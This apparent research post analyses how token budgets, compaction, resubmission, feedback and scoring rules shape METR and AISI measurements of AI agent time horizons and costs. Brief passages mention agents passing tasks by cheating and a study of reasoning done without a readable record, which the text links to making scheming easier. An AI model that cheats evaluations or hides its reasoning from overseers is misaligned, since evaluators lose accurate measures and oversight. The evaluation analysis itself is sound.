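Model release dates probably explain some of the difference in size between the effects AISI and METR found, because newer models benefit more from large budgets. AISI's suite includes models released up to April 2026, whereas METR's two checks used models from November 2025. Release dates cannot explain all of the difference, because Opus 4.5 appears in both. On AISI's cyber tasks, its curve was still rising at 50 million tokens, at least by the low standard described above, while on METR's tasks, quadrupling its budget changed little.

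**Compaction.** AISI used it throughout, but Claude Code uses it too, so a lack of compaction can't explain the result for Opus 4.5.

Compaction may also work less well than intended. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. It compared each agent's progress with what the agent would gain by starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. It used Elo ratings, which are used in chess to express how likely one player is to beat another, to put different problems on one scale.

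If one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m, all n + m attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to m. On the Elo scale this is a difference of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points, so making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points on any problem. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. After the first few compactions their gains fell to 400 points or less, and at the largest budgets all four agents gained less than 400 in the pooled results.

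The agents in Liu and colleagues' study were still improving, so they had not strictly reached a plateau. But continuing from their accumulated history no longer worked better than starting over. Two plausible causes are lost information and attachment to an early approach, which a summary would preserve. The best human contestants on the same kind of problem kept improving for days and overtook the agents, which suggests that better solutions were still possible when the agents slowed down.

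In AISI's cyber tests, the scaffold gave the agent feedback on whether it had succeeded, and the agent could continue after a failed attempt. METR's agent decides for itself when it has finished, and a wrong submission ends the run, leaving the rest of the budget unused. METR's data may therefore plateau because the agent stops working rather than because further work would be useless.

McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback mattered a great deal on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On the two software benchmarks the gains were nearly the same in both conditions. This makes it less likely that knowing whether an answer is correct explains the disagreement over software. It does not test whether being allowed to continue after a wrong answer explains it, since both of their conditions allowed that. (How much repeated submissions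 add is a question about scoring rules as well as tokens.)

How much extra tokens help probably depends on how well the agent's own checks agree with the final score. An agent attacking a system can try many routes, and it usually knows when one has worked. Dead ends use tokens but do little harm. In software tasks, an agent can write a program that passes its own tests but fails the hidden ones, and more tokens do not help if it sees no reason to keep looking. AISI likewise finds that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, as they can by running code or testing an exploit. That description also covers software, and extra computation does help on TerminalBench. But software tasks vary in how well the agent's checks agree with the final score.

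AISI's figures are 80% horizons, while METR's checks used 50% horizons. A tight token limit should affect an 80% horizon more, because four out of five runs must finish within the budget, including some slow ones, whereas a 50% horizon needs only the faster half. But tasks near a model's 80% horizon are shorter and need fewer tokens, so the net effect is unclear.

Task type and the stopping rule seem the most likely explanations for the result on Opus 4.5, but the existing tests do not separate their effects. Rerunning METR's tasks under AISI's rule, so that a wrong submission no longer ended the run, would help by showing whether the plateau moved.

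### How many more tokens does a longer task need?

AISI compared token use with human time on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. Longer tasks needed more tokens in both suites, including METR's. AISI describes the relationship as a power law,

tokens needed = c × (human time)^a

with c a constant and a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs only 1.6 times as many.

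AISI increased the token budget 20-fold. Under the law, the longest task an agent can complete within its budget should then become 20^(1/a) times as long, which is 20 times for a = 1 and 72 times for a = 0.7. The measured 80% horizon became only about seven times as long.

Part of the reason is that tokens are not the only limit. With a budget of 50 million tokens, a model may have enough tokens for a 40-hour task but lack the ability to do it. As the budget grows, lack of ability replaces lack of tokens as the main cause of failure, and the horizon approaches a ceiling. The law also describes the successful runs that use the fewest tokens, whereas an 80% horizon depends on ordinary runs and even fairly slow ones.

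But the exponent itself may be too low. AISI also offers a rule of thumb, in which a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. From a minute to an hour, human time rises 60-fold and token use about 1,000-fold. This gives

a = ln 1000 / ln 60 ≈ 1.7

and from an hour to a 40-hour week the same calculation gives about 1.9. "Thousands" and "millions" are loose terms, but even if token use rose only 100-fold between a minute and an hour, the exponent would be 1.1, still above AISI's fitted range. With an exponent of 1.7 to 1.9, a 20-fold budget would extend the longest affordable task by a factor of 5 or 6, slightly less than the increase AISI measured.

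A fit to successful runs could be too flat for several reasons. Long tasks that needed more tokens than the limit allowed are missing from the successes, so the limit affects the fitted law as well as the horizon. Errors in the human times also flatten the fitted line. Even a one-minute task requires the model to read its instructions, which raises token use at the short end. AISI has described the underlying analysis as forthcoming, so the discrepancy may turn out to have a simpler explanation. The exponent may describe how human time scales with tokens, rather than how tokens scale with human time. In that case, a 20-fold increase in the token budget would extend the longest task that fits within it 8- to 20-fold.

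The seven-fold increase is consistent with both a steep law in which tokens were the main limit throughout and a proportional law in which ability became the main limit at some point.

METR's plateaus are consistent with either version. Suppose an hour-long task takes one to two million tokens. Under a proportional law, a task at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes takes roughly 3 to 5 million, which is about where METR saw the gains become modest. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the same assumption gives 12 to 24 million tokens, and an exponent of 1.7 gives about 70 to 140 million. These numbers are only illustrative, because token counts differ a lot between scaffolds. But a budget at which one model plateaus may be too small for the next model. The budget has to grow with the horizon, or the measured doubling time will be affected too.

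### Horizons with almost no tokens and with a billion

At the strictest limit, the model must answer without writing down any reasoning. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured time horizons this way on easy mathematics problems. He wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do without leaving a readable record, because hidden reasoning would make scheming easier. Using METR's fitting method, he estimated a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5.

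With a scaffold and millions of tokens, the same model has a horizon of several hours on METR's software tasks. The ratio of the two horizons doesn't measure what the tokens contribute, because the tasks are different. Greenblatt's human times are also less reliable than METR's. He had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The estimates seemed roughly reasonable to him, but he would have preferred real measurements.

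*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, is at the upper extreme of token budgets. The agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation, and test its own version against visible examples. Hidden tests prevent it from simply memorising the expected outputs. The scaffold is a simple ReAct loop with compaction, so the agent has the feedback and memory management that seem to make large budgets useful.

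The original study allowed one billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. Epoch AI now allows ten billion tokens and seven days for its public leaderboard. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per attempt, even on tasks that would take a person weeks, whereas one MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

With budgets of this size, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so the agent did not strictly solve the task, but Epoch AI considers the result nearly perfect.

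The run shows that with a $10 limit, Opus 4.7 would have failed a task that it could almost completely solve for $251. It does not show that the model has a time horizon of several weeks, because a horizon requires a success rate over many tasks of known length, and the human time for gotree is an estimate with an eight-fold range. The task is also unusually favourable to an agent, because the agent can check any behaviour of the new program against the original. The model may have seen gotree's code during training, although agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did.

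## Is part of the measured growth bought with more computation?

If a larger token budget lengthens a model's horizon, the choice of budgets can also change the trend across models. AISI argues that a fixed token budget hides part of the growth, because newer models could do much more with a larger one. Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argues that METR's trend overstates the growth users can afford, because METR lets each model run until extra computation stops helping, regardless of cost.

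AISI and Ord could both be right, since AISI asks what models can do and Ord asks what they can do at a reasonable price. AISI has good evidence that larger budgets steepen the trend on its cyber tasks, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Ord has good evidence that the last part of a model's horizon is expensive, but much weaker evidence that agents are becoming more expensive per hour of human work.

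### Why the cyber trend is steeper with more tokens

AISI fitted a trend to the 80% horizons of frontier models from the past year, once with 2.5 million tokens per task and once with 50 million. The trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The news site The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one (*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*).

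McFadyen and colleagues split a model's improvement into three parts, which helps show why the budget matters. Reach is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks, and reliability is the share of its attempts at those tasks that succeed.

Efficiency gains in newer models steepen the measured trend at small token budgets, while gains in the ability to solve tasks that need many tokens steepen it at large ones. Suppose an older model cannot solve a task at all, and a newer one solves it with 8 million tokens. This improvement shows up with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 2.5 million. Now suppose the older model needs 4 million tokens for another task and the newer one needs 2 million. Both succeed with the larger budget, so the results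 show no progress, but only the newer model succeeds with the smaller one.

McFadyen and colleagues found that later models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed and were more reliable on five. They needed fewer output tokens on only four. The efficiency gain was largest on the cyber tasks, which should have helped the small-budget trend. Since the large-budget trend was steeper anyway, the gains in reach and reliability must have outweighed it. These gains were also concentrated on the harder cyber tasks, where a small budget is most likely to hide them. (Progress was not uniform. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.)

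AISI's numbers also imply that the extra tokens barely lengthened the time horizons of the frontier models of a year ago. With a doubling time of 79 days, the middle of The Decoder's range, the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles 4.6 times a year. The horizon at the larger budget, whose trend is 60% steeper, doubles 7.4 times. The ratio between the two therefore grows about sevenfold in a year. At the current frontier the ratio is about seven (14 hours against 2), so a year earlier it must have been close to one.

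The ratio can't keep growing at this rate. If the tokens a task needs are proportional to its length, a 20-fold budget can lengthen the horizon at most about 20 times. Going from 7 to 20 takes another 1.5 doublings, or roughly half a year at the recent pace. With the lowest exponent AISI fitted, 0.7, the limit would be higher and take a little over a year to reach. After that, the two trends should run roughly in parallel. The 60% is probably specific to the period in which models learned to use large budgets, and a poor guide to the difference between the trends in later years.

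The exact figure of 14 hours is also doubtful. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes a cyber suite whose longest task took a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI considered horizons impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the newest models passed nearly every task. Its later analysis used a penalised fit, which keeps the estimate finite in such cases, so the 14-hour figure probably depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

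AISI's explanation that a small budget mainly cuts off the longest tasks does not fit the newest models' results well. Within 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, needing more tokens only for the sixth. The frontier horizon of about two hours at this budget must then come from failures on shorter tasks, from the penalty, or from drawing one line through several models. The finding that the trend is steeper with more tokens is more reliable than any of the individual horizons it is based on.

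### Why AISI's earlier estimate was 4.7 months

In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or about 143 days. The newer estimate is 67 to 91 days, even though both use 80% horizons and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The estimates differ because they cover different models. The earlier one used models going back to late 2024 and came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which substantially exceeded the trend. The newer one starts later and includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

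A doubling time of 143 days gives about 2.6 doublings a year, while 79 days gives 4.6. If the faster rate held for a year, the frontier would end the year at about four times the horizon that the older trend predicted. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a new trend or an isolated break. Its older estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model, but that check covered only the models before Mythos Preview.

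The larger token budget explains only part of the difference between a doubling time of 4.7 months and one of 40 to 50 days. The shorter doubling time means growth is about three times faster. The newer set of models accounts for a factor of about 1.8, and the larger budget for the remaining 1.6 to 1.8. AISI's estimate had already fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February with the token limit unchanged, so the period measured matters at least as much as the budget.

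The recent jump may also be specific to cyber tasks. AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizons on software tasks doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4.0 months.

### What an hour of human work costs an agent

Ord wanted to know whether the cost of running agents was growing faster than their horizons. He asked METR how much it spent on each model, but METR said the totals would be misleading. It runs agents until their performance levels off, and sometimes far longer, so the total can be many times the amount needed to reach the measured horizon. Ord instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the 50% horizon that several models reach against the cost of the tokens they use.

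He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the number of hours the task takes a human. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends $20 attempting a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent runs.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touches the curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before this point and less than doubles it afterwards. He also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The choice of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary, as Ord admits, because a plateau has no sharp beginning.

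On this chart, a human engineer costs at best $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, OpenAI's o3 costs $40 an hour, and xAI's Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents. Grok 4's cost rises to $13 an hour where its final plateau begins, and o3's rises to $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. One o3 attempt at a task of that length therefore costs about $525 and fails half the time, while a person would do the task for $180.

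GPT-5's cost rises steeply with task length. It costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per attempt. Making the horizon 2.7 times as long thus took about 24 times as much money per attempt. A buyer who would pay only the lower hourly price would be limited to the 45-minute horizon. Horizons on METR's first task suite had doubled every 165 days since 2023, and at that rate the shorter horizon is equivalent to a delay of nearly eight months.

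The chart shows the horizon agents reach under each spending limit, but most successful runs finish well below the limit. The expensive end of the curve depends on a small number of slow runs. A user who lets an agent spend up to $240 will usually pay much less when it succeeds, though failed runs may use the whole amount. The prices in the chart are therefore consistent with the 2025 finding by Kwa and colleagues that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay.

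### Are the hourly costs rising?

Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend increasingly describes performance that is possible but uneconomical, and practical use will fall further behind the trend.

Ord acknowledges weaknesses in his analysis. The chart includes only some models. Some curves jump at the end because the agent waits until the last moment to submit, which makes it hard to say where they flatten. Ord also did not calculate a correlation or plot hourly cost against release date. He was puzzled by how much more OpenAI's models cost than the others. METR seems to have estimated their prices from those of o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens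 instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

Ord's conclusion that a model's last gains are expensive holds despite the doubtful prices. If o3's tokens really cost a third as much, its hourly cost falls to about $13 at the sweet spot and $117 at the full horizon, which is still about nine times as much. His other finding, the apparent rise in hourly costs from model to model, may not hold, because it depends on comparing OpenAI's models with others.

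Grok 4 is a counterexample to a simple rise in hourly cost over time. It came out about three months after o3, and its horizon on the first suite was slightly longer, 109 minutes against 94 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). On Ord's figures, Grok 4 cost a hundredth as much per hour as o3 when each was at its sweet spot, and about a twenty-seventh as much near their plateaus. Even if OpenAI's prices were five times too high, Grok 4 would still be much cheaper.

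There is also a question of what counts as buying progress with computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that the cost per task can rise for two reasons. An agent may take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may use more computation relative to the human cost of the same task. In symbols, the cost of an attempt at the horizon is

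C = r × h

where h is the horizon and r is Ord's hourly cost. If h doubles while r stays the same, C doubles too, but the agent is no less competitive with a person than before. Developers can repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. Progress that comes from raising r has to end somewhere around the human wage.

Ord makes the same distinction, so the disagreement is mostly about the facts. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress during 2025 came from longer horizons at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the mathematics olympiad results. Its post illustrates this hypothesis with invented data and does not test it.

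Two results from 2026 give a rough check on whether hourly costs have risen with horizons. AISI paid at most $60 per attempt when it introduced its limit of 50 million tokens. If that still holds for the newest models, an attempt at a task at a 14-hour horizon costs at most about $4 per hour of human work. Opus 4.7's near-perfect rebuild of the gotree toolkit cost $251, and Epoch AI estimated that the job would take a human 2 to 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks, the cost was between 40 cents and $3 per hour of human work. Neither figure is comparable to METR's chart, because AISI's tasks are a different kind of work and gotree was a favourable task on which the agent happened to do very well. But both are far below o3's $350 an hour, even though the tasks were much longer. One would not expect this if hourly costs had risen steadily with horizons.

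### How quickly do high prices fall?

All the models in Ord's analysis were state of the art when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this leaves out how fast a given capability becomes cheaper afterwards. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The cost falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, run models more efficiently, and teach them to reason more concisely, and because chips improve.

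In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about three in eight months. That is equivalent to a factor of about five per year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

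Other work has similar findings. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software tests fell remarkably fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The second result is less relevant here because a model that is cheap per token can use many more tokens on each task. Epoch AI also does not consider its earlier price data ideal evidence, since they leave out reasoning models.

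If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, o3's price of $350 an hour would drop below the human price of $120 within six to eight months. It would take 9 to 13 months if we also count the half of attempts that fail, assuming a user could spot the failures at no cost.

Whether the affordable trend grows more slowly than METR's depends on how these price falls compare with the rise in hourly cost at the frontier. Suppose each new horizon first becomes available at an hourly cost that grows by a factor G per year, and the cost of any fixed capability then falls by a factor F per year. The time until a horizon becomes affordable increases by ln G / ln F years for every year of progress. The doubling time of the affordable horizon is therefore

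affordable doubling time = measured doubling time × (1 + ln G / ln F)

If frontier hourly costs don't rise, G is 1 and the logarithm is zero. Affordable horizons then follow the published ones with a constant delay and grow just as fast. If frontier hourly costs double every year while fixed capabilities become five times cheaper, affordable horizons take 43% longer to double, or about 187 days instead of 131. Ord is right that the gap would widen in this case, but affordable horizons would still grow exponentially.

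The fall in prices may not fully carry over to agents working on long tasks. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, and that models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI also expects that a shortage of chips would push up the price of frontier models, especially for processing the long histories that agents produce, even as cheaper models catch up with today's frontier. This would raise G without necessarily lowering F much.

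Gundlach and colleagues make the same distinction. They found, as quoted in a note on capability metrics by METR (July 2026), that a fixed capability gets dramatically cheaper while frontier performance keeps requiring higher spending. Ord's chart is about the price of frontier performance and Epoch AI's estimate is about the price of a fixed capability, so the two do not contradict each other.

### Do METR's mixed budgets distort its trend?

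METR has given models different token budgets. GPT-5 had 16 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million, and Opus 4.5 had 8 million. If later models had systematically received larger budgets than a fair comparison required, some of the measured growth would come from the budgets.

Among these three models, token budgets did not rise with the time horizon. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon and the smallest budget. The budgets are also not directly comparable, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's scaffold used more tokens per action. METR warns that comparing absolute token use between models can be misleading.

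If every model has reached its plateau, the size of the budget doesn't affect the measured horizon. METR's test with a quadrupled budget suggests that Opus 4.5 has reached its plateau, but it is less certain that GPT-5 has. According to Ord, METR originally published the cost chart to show that it might have stopped GPT-5's runs too early. If it did, GPT-5's measured horizon is somewhat too low, and the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 looks a little faster than it was.

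A difference in budgets would change the fitted trend more if the capability curve is steep or the period is short. If the latest model gets four times the budget of the earliest, its horizon gains 0.2 doublings at Ord's saturation point, where the slope is one tenth. It would gain about 1.3 doublings if tokens mattered as much as they do on AISI's cyber tasks. The table shows what a measured doubling time of 131 days would become without this gain, with the fit simplified to a line between the first and last models.

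| Period | Measured doubling time | Corrected, near saturation | Corrected, with AISI's cyber slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 months (GPT-4 to Opus 4.5) | 131 days | about 135 days | about 160 days |
| 12 months | 131 days | about 140 days | about 245 days |

METR's own checks place its recent models in the third column, where the effect is small. The wide interval around each horizon would also make the effect hard to notice. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and using four times the tokens near saturation raises the horizon by about 15%. The last column shows that trends fitted to a single year of models are far more sensitive to a change of budget than the trend fitted to the long series.

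Changes to the task suite have already had a larger effect. When METR moved to TH1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the measured doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to noise.

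None of this answers Ord's objection. Even if every model is on its plateau and the trend fairly measures their best performance, METR may have spent more per human hour on the later models. But a small fixed budget would not have been a neutral alternative. On METR's later chart, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets, so a trend measured there would have shown performance declining.

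### Which trend answers which question

The plateau is the right basis for judging whether a model could do something catastrophic, because a developer or a government could easily pay $350 an hour for an important task. But some curves have no plateau within the tested range, and METR notes that the measure is not well defined in that case. AISI can therefore only give horizons at stated budgets for its cyber suite and treat them as lower bounds.

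A fixed token limit helps check that measured growth comes from better models and not just from larger budgets. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this reason, and to keep the newest models from passing almost every task, though it acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. A single small budget favors models that use tokens efficiently, but it hides what models can do with more. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over a large shared range of budgets, which would show both their efficiency and what they can do with more tokens.

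For forecasting when agents will replace paid work, cost matters more than tokens, and the spending limit should grow with the length of the task. If the limit were a tenth of a human wage of $120 an hour, an agent could spend $12 on a one-hour task and $168 on a 14-hour one. Unlike a fixed token budget, this limit avoids giving agents too little for long tasks, and it excludes performance that costs more than a person. Ord would like METR to plot hourly cost against release date, which would show how far a trend measured under such a limit departs from the published one.

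METR has tried a related measure, the expenditure horizon, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the worse one above it. *METR introduces a new metric*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

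METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. The difference between the older and newer agents does not depend on it. Both had the same spending limit and only the newer agents achieved anything, so a larger budget cannot explain the progress, at least on this task.

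## What difference do extra attempts and scoring rules make?

An evaluator can use a budget for one long attempt at a task or several separate ones. If one success is enough to count the task as solved, extra attempts can only raise the score. They raise it more when the agent failed through bad luck than when it cannot do the task. Four attempts instead of one would roughly double GPT-5's horizon. Agents also pass some tasks by cheating, so the evaluator must decide how to score those passes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision changes the horizon by a factor of more than 20.

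### Someone has to pick the right attempt

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown. An evaluator with n recorded runs, c of them successful, can instead work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains at least one success:

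pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in six runs, only one of the 15 possible sets of four runs consists entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 14/15, or 93%. METR fits its curve to the average success rate over its six runs, not to pass@6, so the repeated runs make the horizon estimate more precise but don't raise it.

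Best-of-k is a stricter measure. The agent makes k attempts, a person or program picks one, and only that one counts. Best-of-k equals pass@k if the selection finds a correct attempt whenever there is one, but is no better than a single attempt if the selection is random. Users don't have the evaluator's hidden tests, so extra attempts help them only where there is another way to recognise correct work. For example, a proof checker can verify formal mathematics, and an attacker can see whether an exploit worked.

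A partly reliable check puts a ceiling on the gain. Suppose it accepts all correct work, but also a share f of incorrect work, and the user takes the first attempt that it accepts. However many attempts the user pays for, the probability of getting correct work cannot exceed

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If an agent succeeds one time in five and retries until a check accepts its answer, and the check lets through a quarter of the wrong answers, its success rate can't exceed 50%, however many attempts it gets. With four attempts it reaches 44%, although pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, is 59%.

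In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. For runs without feedback, they also tried scoring only the first or last submission, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. This must refer to scoring by the last submission, since first submissions did clearly worse there. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

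### What four attempts would do for GPT-5

GPT-5 always solves about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate with one attempt is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 50%. Four attempts change only the mixed third, where the chance of at least one success (pass@4) is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%. The overall success rate becomes 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.94, or about 65%. With the slope of 0.58 per doubling used earlier, this lengthens the horizon from 137 minutes to about 280.

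Applying the formula for independent attempts to the overall rate of 50% would be a mistake, because it assumes the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task. This gives a success rate of 94% and a horizon of about 59 hours. The table compares the two calculations.

| Attempts | Success, METR's mix of tasks | Horizon multiplied by | Success, every task a coin flip | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
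| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.5 | 75% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 65% | 2.1 | 94% | 26 |
| 10 | 67% | 2.3 | 99.9% | about 4,100 |

With METR's mix, four attempts bring nearly the whole gain, because no number of attempts helps on tasks that the agent can't do.

The doubling is a rough estimate, partly because METR does not report how success rates vary within the mixed third. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, four attempts would raise overall success to 60% and lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.6. On the other hand, some of the tasks that look impossible may just be hard. An agent with a one-in-ten chance on a task will fail six runs in a row 53% of the time. If half of the apparently impossible tasks were like this, four attempts would raise overall success to about 70% instead of 65%.

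METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included two software projects that would probably take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. METR ran the model twice and an early checkpoint three times on each project. All ten attempts failed, although one stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5's had. Extra attempts would probably have added little, but five failures per project cannot rule out a success rate of 10% or even 20%.

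Repeated attempts can still be a better use of money than longer runs, if the user can check the results. Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from a quadrupled token budget. Four attempts with the original budget would have cost at most about the same. If Opus 4.5's results varied as much as GPT-5's, those attempts could have doubled its horizon under a pass@4 rule.

### The composite agent

In November 2025, METR combined the results of different agents in a similar way to find out how long a horizon its first task suite could still measure. It calculated the horizon of a hypothetical "composite" agent that performs as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR considered problematic. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

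METR says the composite's horizon is significantly biased upward. The composite uses the best agent for each task, chosen after seeing the results, so it rewards luck as well as ability. It may also include runs in which an agent cheated. For example, if ten agents each make six attempts at a task with a 50% chance of success per attempt, the highest success rate among them will average about 80% through luck alone.

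The composite's horizon was 3.7 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, and luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If only a third of tasks had uncertain results, as with GPT-5, selecting the luckiest of ten equal agents would raise overall success from 50% to about 60% and make the horizon 1.6 times as long. Much of the rest could come from real differences between the agents, with each able to do some tasks that the others could not.

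A user could benefit from those differences only by knowing in advance which agent to use, or by running them all and recognising the correct result. METR does not believe that anyone could build a composite agent that comes close to this performance with only one attempt per task. The 10-hour figure is therefore a useful check that the suite had room for better agents, but it does not show what the agents of 2025 could have achieved with better coordination.

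### Letting the agent submit again

METR's agents get one submission per run, while McFadyen and colleagues let theirs resubmit, with or without feedback on correctness. The table compares the success rate on the first submission with the highest rate reached after resubmissions.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Success multiplied by | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
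| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 1.71 | 1.39 | 2.03 |

The two software benchmarks are the closest to METR's tasks. At GPT-5's slope, the gain on TerminalBench would make a time horizon about 1.7 times as long, and the gain on SWE-Bench Pro would make it twice as long. METR's single-submission rule could therefore matter about as much as the choice of scaffold, or more. But the comparison probably overstates what an agent working alone would gain, because a correct submission counted even if the model later abandoned it. A model that expects another chance may also check its first answer less carefully than METR's agents do.

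Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. McFadyen and colleagues excluded the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

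Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the model working on the problem. Among runs that eventually succeeded on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, those with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without. Being told that an answer is wrong can prompt the model to look for another, whereas without feedback it tends to repeat itself until the run ends. Most of the gain came within three or four submissions on SWE-Bench Pro and within 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

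Whether an evaluator should give feedback depends on whether the agent would have it in actual use. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an external check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. An attacker gets such feedback from the target, so it is reasonable for AISI to give it in cyber tasks. Someone with an unsolved expert question has nobody to confirm the answer, so the doubling on Humanity's Last Exam is a poor guide to what they would get.

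### One deep run or ten shallow ones

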